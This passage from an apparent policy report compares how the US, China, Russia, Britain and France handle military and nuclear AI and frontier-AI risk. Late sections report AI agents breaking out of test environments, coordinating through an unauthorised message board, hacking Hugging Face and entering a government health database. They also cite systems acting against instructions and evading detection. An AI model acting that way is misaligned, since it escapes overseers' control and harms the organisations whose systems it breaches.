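Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' better judgement. This is possible, but the cadets were all American, while the comparison group came from nine countries and had taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also got 77 per cent of practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the comparison group, although the gap in judgement remained after the researchers allowed for this.

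Other studies of soldiers also find caution. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions, the level closest to nuclear planning. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) found that American service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a near-equal opponent. Their trust depended on a system's technical design, its effectiveness and the rules governing it.

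The largest military sample comes from outside the five permanent members. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), researchers rebuilt a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack could cause heavy collateral damage. Participants were less averse when the recommendations came with explanations.

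These results are evidence against the common assumption that a person in the loop will approve whatever the computer recommends. They are less reassuring about nuclear warning, because rejecting good advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. A nuclear crew that distrusted its software might likewise ignore a correct report that no attack was under way.

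Experiments on individuals also miss habits that people learn from their organisation. Horowitz and Kahn point out that when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, established practice was to default to the automatic settings. An officer with good judgement may still follow a procedure of trusting the machine. None of these military studies tested British, Chinese, French or Russian officers, so they cannot show whether the five countries' armed forces differ.

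### What automation does to a nuclear threat

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether an automated launch system might frighten an opponent into giving way, using the British public and members of Parliament as subjects.

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because an attack would bring devastating retaliation. Strategists compare such a confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer might have the same effect, since a computer takes no account of the consequences unless someone programs it to.

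In the researchers' scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps the decision to launch for himself, and in the other he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

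The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

| Participants | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacks | Support for attacking anyway | Expected risk of accidental Russian use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK adults, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher | Lower | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
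| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About the same, at 39 per cent | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not, but between 42 and 47 per cent supported military action in each version. Schwartz and Horowitz had told participants in this experiment outright that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. They removed that phrase from the second experiment, which may be why the effect on willingness to fight became less certain.

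The politicians were more willing to back down when a computer was in charge, yet they did not think Russia was any more likely to use its weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates in that case, or may have thought voters would more readily accept an unprecedented threat as an excuse. The sample was small, and each politician saw both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

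*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) summarised the research as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This summary fits the first experiment but oversimplifies the other two. The best-supported result is that the British public finds an automated threat both more believable and more likely to cause an accidental nuclear war.

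If that is right, a government could clearly see the danger of automation and still want it, because the threat depends on the opponent's fear. General Pierre Réal describes the same effect from the target's side when he worries about French "self-dissuasion."

A real government would find it harder to exploit this fear than the experiments suggest. Participants were told as a fact that the system was switched on, but a real opponent would have to believe a claim about secret software. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because it had not promised to maintain human control. Russia has since made that promise, and openly automating a launch would break it. The experiments also tested only the target's reaction, and only in Britain, so they provide no evidence about whether Russian leaders would accept the loss of control.

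### Polls on trust and worry

Polls about AI in everyday life are far more common than experiments about war. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. Nine per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited.

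Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports a spring 2025 poll of 25 countries, including the United States, Britain and France but not China or Russia. According to IT-Online, 34 per cent of people in the median country were mainly concerned about AI and 16 per cent were mainly excited, and the United States was among the countries with the most concern.

In a June 2026 poll by the research firm Public First, which also left out China and Russia, just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of geopolitical rivalries (GZERO Media, 2026). These concerns probably include jobs and fraud as well as war, so the result doesn't show that people fear AI more than they fear Russia or China.

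*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China, interviewed between November 2024 and January 2025. Worldwide, only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, but 66 per cent relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, according to The New Times. People who say they distrust AI may still depend on it, which is a reason to be careful with polls that ask only about trust.

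The polling firm Ipsos (2026) found that attitudes in the 32 countries of its latest survey had changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. Its older surveys give the clearest view of China. In late 2021 Ipsos asked people in all five states whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Those who agreed made up 78 per cent of respondents in China, about half in Russia, and fewer than 40 per cent in Britain, France and the United States. In 2024 the figures were 83 per cent in China and 39 per cent in the United States.

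Polls also measure trust between countries, which affects how they see each other's weapons. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2026* (2026) includes a poll of about 1,000 people in each of several large countries. People in every country surveyed saw the United States as more threatening than a year before. Respondents in Britain, France and the United States still considered Russia a much greater threat than the United States, but those in China did not.

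| Survey | Subject | Missing from the five |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn, 2022 | Reliance on AI in a military task | None, but no results by country |
| Ipsos, late 2021 | Benefits and drawbacks of AI products | None |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Trust in AI and use of it | Russia |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Concern and excitement about AI | China, Russia |
| Public First, 2026 | Top concerns for the next five years | China, Russia |
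| Munich Security Conference, 2026 | Threats, including other countries | Russia |

### Reading Chinese and Russian answers

The survey gap between China and the three Western states is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but it may exaggerate the difference in opinion. Online samples in China include too many educated city-dwellers, who probably gain more from AI than farmers do. The Chinese government also promotes AI as a national priority, so calling it beneficial is a safe answer for cautious respondents. Russians also have to be careful when answering questions that involve the armed forces.

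Chinese and Russian participants risk nothing by changing an answer about the shape of a wing, so their behaviour in the aircraft test is probably more trustworthy than their stated opinions. Breaking down the existing data from that test by country would therefore be more useful than another poll on trust.

Chinese enthusiasm for AI products is also weak evidence of how people in China view AI and nuclear weapons, because the polls covered only products. A person can like an AI translation app and still fear an American program that hunts for Chinese missiles.

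Public opinion may influence the people who write nuclear doctrine in some of the five countries. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog 2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British officials in policy jobs. The participants became notably more willing to endorse nuclear first use against an opponent without nuclear weapons when the researchers told them that the public strongly supported a nuclear strike. Public fear of automated launch might similarly restrain a British or American government, but the experiment did not ask about AI or include officials from China, France or Russia.

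## What the five states build and how fast

Military programmes add to the evidence from polls by showing which AI risks a government accepts in practice. SIPRI (2024) found that all nine nuclear-armed states, including the five permanent members, had shown interest in advanced AI for their armed forces. This AI varies widely in how closely it is connected to nuclear weapons.

Nuclear systems, such as warheads and terminals that receive launch orders, have only a nuclear role. Dual-use systems, such as bombers that can carry either kind of weapon and satellites that detect any missile launch, serve both nuclear and conventional war. SIPRI counts this overlap, especially in missiles, among the most destabilizing developments in nuclear forces. Conventional systems, such as attack drones, have no nuclear role, but SIPRI (2025) warns that AI in them could still affect nuclear escalation.

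| State | Nuclear systems | Dual-use systems | Conventional systems | Stated safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Warhead design and upkeep; possible uses in command equipment | B-52 maintenance and sensors | GenAI.mil, Maven, test aircraft flown by AI | Human in the loop for nuclear decisions | Mostly official, but many nuclear entries are only possible uses |
| China | None confirmed | Possible uses in missile guidance, bombers and early warning | Satellites, drones, undersea vehicles | Human control of "relevant weapons systems" | Contracts, research papers, press reports |
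| Russia | None confirmed in command or weapons | Very little published | Attack drones in Ukraine | "Decisive human involvement" in nuclear matters | Wreckage, official claims |
| United Kingdom | None announced | Planned F-35A aircraft | Targeting network, submarine detection | Ministry rules on AI risk | Official plans |
| France | None announced | Rafale aircraft | Defence AI agency and its projects | No fully autonomous lethal weapons | Official announcements |

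### American nuclear forces: many possible uses

Saalman searched official documents, technical papers and press reports for evidence of AI in each system of the Chinese, Indian and American forces. The strongest evidence of American use concerns the warheads themselves. In March 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, released a strategy for using AI to design parts, improve manufacturing and inspect ageing weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, including for work on nuclear weapons security. Mistakes in such work are serious, but scientists usually have months to find them.

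The evidence about nuclear command is much weaker. Saalman reports that the US Air Force's Nuclear Weapons Center sees potential for AI in radio receivers, terminals for bomber crews and the conference system that connects the president with advisers, but she does not report that any of this equipment already uses AI. She found no explicit mention of AI in the Trident missile, and says the Minuteman III does not learn or adapt as an AI system would.

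Bombers fall in between. Drones scan the surface of B-52s for damage, and in 2023 the Air Force announced plans to fit the aircraft with pods carrying AI-driven sensors. Saalman infers that the B-2 bomber probably has similar technology because it needs similar abilities. Her broad survey includes a hardened communications unit that is not obviously AI, and she describes the F-22 fighter as technically nuclear-capable although the Air Force gives it no nuclear role. The survey is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for AI than for counting the AI systems in service.

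The United States is also replacing most of its nuclear forces at the same time, with new submarines, bombers, land-based missiles and command systems. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, calls this a "once every 70-year period of modernization" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. Engineers' decisions about whether to leave room for AI in the new command systems may hold for several decades.

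The United States and China each seem to expect the other's AI to find where they now hide their nuclear missiles. In a 2024 report that Saalman cites, Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, suggested exploring truck-mounted nuclear missiles, partly because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines. Chinese strategists worry that American AI will find China's truck-mounted missiles.

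### Speed as a policy

The Pentagon's conventional programmes have moved much faster. On 9 January 2026 it issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented the new approach in a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The AI memorandum set up seven priority projects, whose leaders had to show progress every month and give their first demonstrations by July, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Every military department and combatant command had 30 days to name at least three more projects.

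Governments rarely write down how much risk they will accept, but this memorandum comes close. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its makers or users intend. If Hegseth meant that, he knowingly accepted that some military AI would not do what they intend. But the sentence before the quoted one is about how quickly the department learns and adopts technology, so he may have meant imperfect coordination between offices.

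His other remarks make the tolerance for error clearer. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he listed test and evaluation among the "barriers" that the department would now treat as operational risks. He also asked for monthly figures on how fast projects deploy AI. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability. This is a fair objection because a project leader whose superiors count only deployments has little reason to delay one for another test. A defender could answer that the Pentagon's old procedures were so slow that software was out of date before anyone could use it. Neither point shows how the department treats nuclear systems, where Scharre and Depp found AI "taking a back seat" in June 2026.

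The most visible result is GenAI.mil, a website that gives military staff access to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini in August 2026. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the 3 million staff had used the site, and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to an official at a conference covered in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from another official. Staff had made 100,000 AI agents with the site by the spring.

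Most of this is office work, far removed from nuclear command. But the same official said the department would put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its special access programmes, its most closely guarded projects. Analysts who write assessments for senior leaders work on such networks, and this is the indirect route that worries Shanahan.

The published safeguards for the site are mainly about security. The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Such tests normally check whether an intruder could get in or secrets could leak, so a model could pass them and still invent a fact about a foreign missile unit.

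### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's conflict with the AI company Anthropic was about who may limit military AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

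In March 2026, after the negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security supply chain risk under two laws. The company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

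Anthropic and the government both worried about AI failing in combat, but they feared different failures. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and feared that a weapon would attack the wrong target. The government feared that a supplier's restrictions would stop a system from working when soldiers needed it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority opinion's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

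On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

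The dispute shows that the Pentagon would rather lose a leading supplier than accept these two limits in a contract. It is weaker evidence that officials consider autonomous weapons safe, because a government might share Anthropic's doubts about the technology and still refuse to let a company decide what its armed forces may do. The dispute did not concern nuclear command.

### China's sensors, missiles and drones

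China's stated aim of "intelligentised" warfare covers almost everything its armed forces do, and Saalman's survey is similarly broad. Some of the best-documented projects are in space. In April 2022 China equipped the Jilin-1 observation satellite with AI that reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. If "precision" is meant in its technical sense, 95 of every 100 objects the program flagged were real, but the figure doesn't measure how many it missed. Press reports also describe an AI-equipped satellite that tracked the American aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, and a radar satellite that imaged the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia.

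Chinese companies are developing underwater drones of many sizes, some of which could help find submarines. In 2020, army units and state-owned space companies ordered parts for aerial drone swarms, including software to manage the swarm and sensors to prevent collisions. Chinese researchers have tested a military AI system with commercial language models to teach it to deal with unpredictable human opponents. The armed forces also use DeepSeek's models for non-combat work.

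Many of these examples come from an American study of Chinese contracts from 2020. A contract is fairly good evidence that a unit wanted a product and had money for it, but it does not show that the product worked or that anyone still uses it six years later.

There is less evidence about AI in systems closer to nuclear weapons. Saalman writes that AI pattern recognition would help the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, to hit moving ships. She considers hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on their way to the target, good candidates for AI guidance. She also writes that China's nuclear-capable H-6N bomber may have software that combines sensor data and helps the crew make decisions. The Chinese discussions of AI that she read do not mention China's submarine-launched missiles. She bases these judgements mostly on what AI could do for each weapon, so they are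 poor evidence of what Chinese officials have chosen to accept.

The stated safeguards are general. China promises human control of relevant weapons, and a military university team that uses AI to simulate battles says the results "assist human decision-making". China also announced in 2025 that it had banned the export of civilian drones for military purposes, but the ban does not restrict China's own military.

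### Do the silos and sensors fit a policy of retaliation?

China has built three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with room for about 320 missiles. SIPRI estimates that China had loaded hundreds of the silos by January 2026 (Defence Industry Europe, *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*). The US Defense Department's estimate of "more than 100" is compatible with this because it is only a minimum.

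China is also thought to be building a layered warning network, according to a 2024 American study cited by Saalman. Alongside the satellites, the network would include over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to see far beyond the range of ordinary radar. Other radars would search for stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. Saalman thinks AI would likely help staff sort through all this data and pass it on in time, but does not say China has installed it.

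Most of what China is building is consistent with its no-first-use pledge. An enemy would need 640 warheads to aim two at each of 320 silos, so the silos greatly increase the number of warheads needed for a disarming attack. Early warning would let China fire the missiles before they were destroyed. Hypersonic gliders can help surviving missiles get past missile defences. China tested one in August 2021 on a rocket that flew partly through orbit.

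The purpose of other programmes is more ambiguous. Retaliating against a city does not require precise guidance, and undersea drones that find submarines could threaten an opponent's second strike. But both would also be useful in a conventional war over Taiwan, where China would want to sink American attack submarines and ships.

The size of China's arsenal is also evidence against a plan for a disarming first strike. Attacking each of the 400 American land-based missiles with two warheads would take 800 warheads, and China has about 620. Even the 1,000 or more that the Pentagon expects China to have by 2030 would not destroy the American submarines at sea. Counting silos cannot rule out that China would use nuclear weapons first for a smaller purpose, such as stopping an invasion fleet.

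The new forces show that China now accepts more risk from false alarms. When it stored nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, a false warning was very unlikely to cause a launch, because crews would have needed time to assemble the weapons. Loaded silos and a three-minute warning system remove much of that delay. Chinese leaders seem to have decided that losing their missiles in a surprise attack is the greater danger. This fits the fear of missed attacks that Saalman found in Chinese engineering papers in 2018, though the decision to build silos does not depend on AI.

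### Russia: drones in Ukraine and silence about command

Russia uses AI most openly in its war against Ukraine, mainly to counter electronic jamming. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by radio, so when Ukrainian troops jam the signal, the drone needs software that can recognise a target and continue alone. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a small computer made by the American company Nvidia.

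Drone wreckage is better evidence than claims made at arms fairs because investigators can examine the parts. They can establish that a drone had a computer powerful enough for AI, but proving how often it chose its own target is harder. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising foreign parts because it wants tighter sanctions.

Russian forces also avoid jamming by flying many of their drones on a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed by radio. This keeps a person in control for the whole flight. Russia uses both cables and AI, so its choice of AI for some drones may depend more on range and cost than on its attitude to autonomous weapons.

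Ukraine has also shown Russia that conventional drones can threaten its nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025 it attacked several Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled close to them, and damaged or destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukrainian officials said the drones could use AI to continue their mission if they lost contact with their pilots. Russian planners therefore have a recent reason to fear an opponent's AI.

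In autumn 2025 Russia tested two unusual nuclear weapons. The Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, and Russia's chief of general staff said it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October. A week later Russia tested the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo as big as a small submarine. President Vladimir Putin had presented both in 2018 as ways around American missile defences.

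Neither test is known to have involved AI. The Poseidon would probably travel for long periods without radio contact, since radio waves barely penetrate seawater, but ordinary navigation software might be enough to follow a route planned in advance. Even without AI, leaders might be unable to recall the weapon, the same problem that led Depp and Scharre to oppose nuclear-armed drones.

The tests are better evidence of Russia's tolerance for technical risk. In August 2019 an explosion on Russia's northern coast killed five nuclear specialists, and American officials linked it to a reactor-powered missile, the Burevestnik. Russia continued with the missile. A government that accepts such dangers to preserve its deterrent might accept risky software for the same purpose. This is only an analogy, though, and a reactor accident is much easier to contain than a false warning of attack.

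There is almost no public information about machine learning in Russia's command system. Officials have talked about AI in robots that guard missile bases, a use far removed from launch decisions. The other public sources are a few articles by military researchers, general promises of human control, and old accounts of Perimeter. They don't establish whether Russia uses a lot of AI in early warning or none.

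### Britain and France: smaller forces, different suppliers

Britain published a Strategic Defence Review in June 2025, and the government accepted all 62 of its recommendations. The review called for a rapid shift towards AI and autonomy. Its main project is a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces, due in 2027 at a cost of more than £1 billion. For example, a drone might find a target, and software might suggest whether a ship, an aircraft or an artillery unit should attack it. The review also set out plans to renew Britain's nuclear weapons, but announced no use of AI in nuclear command.

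Another British plan, Atlantic Bastion, bears more directly on nuclear deterrence. The Royal Navy wants to use ships, aircraft, uncrewed vessels and AI to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic, partly to protect Britain's own missile submarines when they leave port. Russia might see the same network as a threat to its missile submarines, even though they mostly patrol farther north. Britain is also funding better ways to detect submarines while its whole nuclear deterrent depends on submarines staying hidden.

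Britain also plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs for NATO. According to Saalman, the American office that runs the F-35 programme has chosen an AI platform to predict maintenance problems. If Britain's aircraft use it, AI will help keep a British nuclear-capable force ready, but it will not influence a decision to use the bombs.

Britain's most detailed safeguard is a set of defence ministry rules from November 2024. They require project teams to assess AI risks and name senior people responsible for them. The ministry publishes few of the assessments, so it is hard to judge how strictly officials apply the rules.

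France set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024, with a planned budget of about €300 million a year. The agency develops AI for all the armed forces and has a classified supercomputer, so it can train models on secret data without sending it to an outside company. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an agreement giving the armed forces access to models from Mistral, a French company. The agreement also covers the atomic energy commission, whose military division designs France's warheads, though this does not mean that Mistral's models help design them.

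French officials insist on national systems because they do not want a foreign government or company to be able to cut them off in a crisis, which is much the same reason France has its own nuclear weapons. The American dispute with Anthropic would strengthen their case, since it showed how quickly an armed force and a supplier can fall out. National control may mean accepting weaker models, because France has less money and computing power than the United States. Despite the policy, France's domestic intelligence service has used software from the American company Palantir for about a decade.

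The categories overlap in France's Rafale aircraft, which fly ordinary combat missions and also carry part of the French nuclear deterrent. Saalman reports that the Rafales France sold to India have a French-made AI accelerator that processes images up to 100 times faster than before. Such a device could help a crew on either kind of mission. France says it will not build fully autonomous lethal weapons, but that promise does not cover a faster image processor.

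### Why building something is weak evidence of confidence

Governments may build risky systems for different reasons. Suppose one government thinks an AI warning program is almost harmless and installs it. A second thinks the program could cause a disastrous false alarm, but installs it anyway because it believes a rival with faster warning would be even more dangerous. Satellite photographs and budgets would look identical, although the two governments have opposite views of the risk. A third might share the second's fears but decide against the program because its submarines allow it to wait.

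American officials have described their reasoning in terms similar to the second government's. Correll said that the first nation to harness AI responsibly in areas such as sensing, planning and command would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO's *Stratcom Commander*. He also said he wanted to preserve human judgement and reduce the risk of miscalculation. Asked about calls to slow AI development, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told the September conference that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", Graham reports. Stanley also said that the spread of AI into everything "scares" him, but mainly because the department might run out of computing power.

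Spending on safeguards is better evidence of how a government sees AI risk than the programme itself. A government that takes a danger seriously but feels forced to run the risk has good reason to pay for independent tests and backup sensors, while one that thinks the danger trivial will see them as a waste of time. By this measure, Hegseth's description of testing as a barrier and a Chinese military university's praise for an official who removed security checks are both more worrying than the number of people using GenAI.mil. But both examples are only statements, and the budgets and test results that would settle the matter are mostly secret, especially for nuclear forces.

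## Positions on loss of control and advanced civilian AI

Private companies build the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models, which are used mostly for purposes unrelated to weapons. Their most distinctive danger is loss of control, in which a system acts against its makers' or users' wishes and nobody can correct it in time. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the incident in a brief summarised in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

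Governments also worry that criminals will misuse AI, that it will put people out of work, and that their countries will depend on foreign suppliers or fall behind others.

### What they signed

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 28 countries that signed its declaration, along with the European Union. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models, through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. Russia did not take part. China attended the next summit, in Seoul six months later, but did not sign the ministers' statement.

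France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and gave more attention to investment and access. About 60 countries, including China and France, signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain and the United States refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Some critics suspected that Britain had refused in order to stay close to Washington, which Downing Street denied.

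According to press reports, all five permanent members endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. Their endorsement is weak evidence of what any of them fear, because the declaration was voluntary and general, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit.

| Text | China | France | Russia | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
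| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Absent | Signed | Signed |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Signed | Signed | Not signed | Refused | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 (at launch) | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| Paris Declaration on safety and security, November 2026 | Not signed | Signed | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |

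The last two texts are more demanding. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and convene states when AI passed certain capability levels (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

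The French trade publication Le Monde Informatique noted France's absence in the headline of its article *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France was probably not indifferent, because it chaired a Security Council meeting on the subject two days later. In November, France and Britain signed a declaration in Paris that cited the Finnish-Norwegian call approvingly. The two countries may have disliked the proposed institution, or France may have preferred to lead with its own text.

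Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. They promised a common framework for testing frontier models, with attention to misuse and to "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Developers also promised to be able to shut down the models they run, even during training. The French safety group CeSIA considered the text too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026).

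The US government did not sign. Among the largest American AI developers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Google and Meta did not.

### Who tests the models

Britain's spending on safeguards suggests that it was the first of the five to take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. It put £100 million into a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute tests models before and after release, and some of its tests address loss of control, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers.

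In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or free speech. The new name brought Britain's language closer to that of the United States, but the institute continued to study loss of control.

The American institute changed more. The Biden administration created it inside the Commerce Department, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests for misuse in cyberattacks and weapons, but its testing has also become partly a way to compete with China. It looks for weaknesses and hidden back doors in foreign models,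 and in September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than American ones and easier to hijack.

France announced its own institute, INESIA, in January 2025. It coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and a measurement laboratory, and is not a separate legal entity. China divides the work between its internet regulator and a network of universities and laboratories called the China AI Safety and Development Association. The regulator requires companies to register public chatbots and check them before release, largely for political content. The association has represented China in dealings with foreign institutes since 2025.

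Russia has had a state-backed consortium for AI security research since 2024. Its members include an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences that studies how attackers can corrupt data or fool a program. No known Russian programme tests the most advanced models for loss of control. This may reflect a lack of concern, but Russia also has no frontier models, and its officials could hardly expect early access to American ones.

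### Rules and official lists of risks

The Chinese government has described loss of control in unusually vivid terms. In the first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, a national standards committee wrote that AI might one day gather resources for itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework also covers misuse, flawed data and damage to employment.

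Chinese authorities released a third version of the framework on 14 September 2026, with an updated classification of risks and new recommendations on countermeasures (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). The framework is guidance and is not binding, while China's binding rules mostly cover content, labelling and security reviews.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, is mostly about removing regulation, building data centres and selling American technology abroad. But it also acknowledges that developers understand little of how frontier models work inside, and proposes research on making the models easier to interpret and control. It presents this mainly as a problem for using AI in defence and other critical fields, not as a reason to slow down. The plan predicts that AI will help workers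 more than replace them, and proposes monitoring the labour market.

France's main AI law is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. An accompanying code of practice names four such risks: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In November 2023, France was still opposing binding requirements for general models, along with Germany and Italy, partly because the rules might hurt young European companies such as Mistral. Britain promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models and then repeatedly postponed the bill.

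### In the Security Council

The differences were already clear at the Security Council's debate on 24 September 2025. Kratsios said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was on the horizon. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, wanted AI to stay under human control.

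A year later, on 23 September 2026, France used its turn as Council president to hold the first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems. The same day, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Three of the briefers described loss of control as a serious danger, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and other reports. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, said some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said badly managed AI could endanger "humanity as a whole", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN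 of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

The five governments replied in different ways, which Xinhua's Chinese-language report summarises:

- The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's abilities must not grow faster than people's capacity to understand, assess and control the risks. He wanted states to write common rules within the UN.
- The British foreign secretary wanted governments to make AI safe and AI companies transparent, and to be better prepared for accidents.
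- Kratsios, for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to press the pause button.
- The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for equal weight on development and security.
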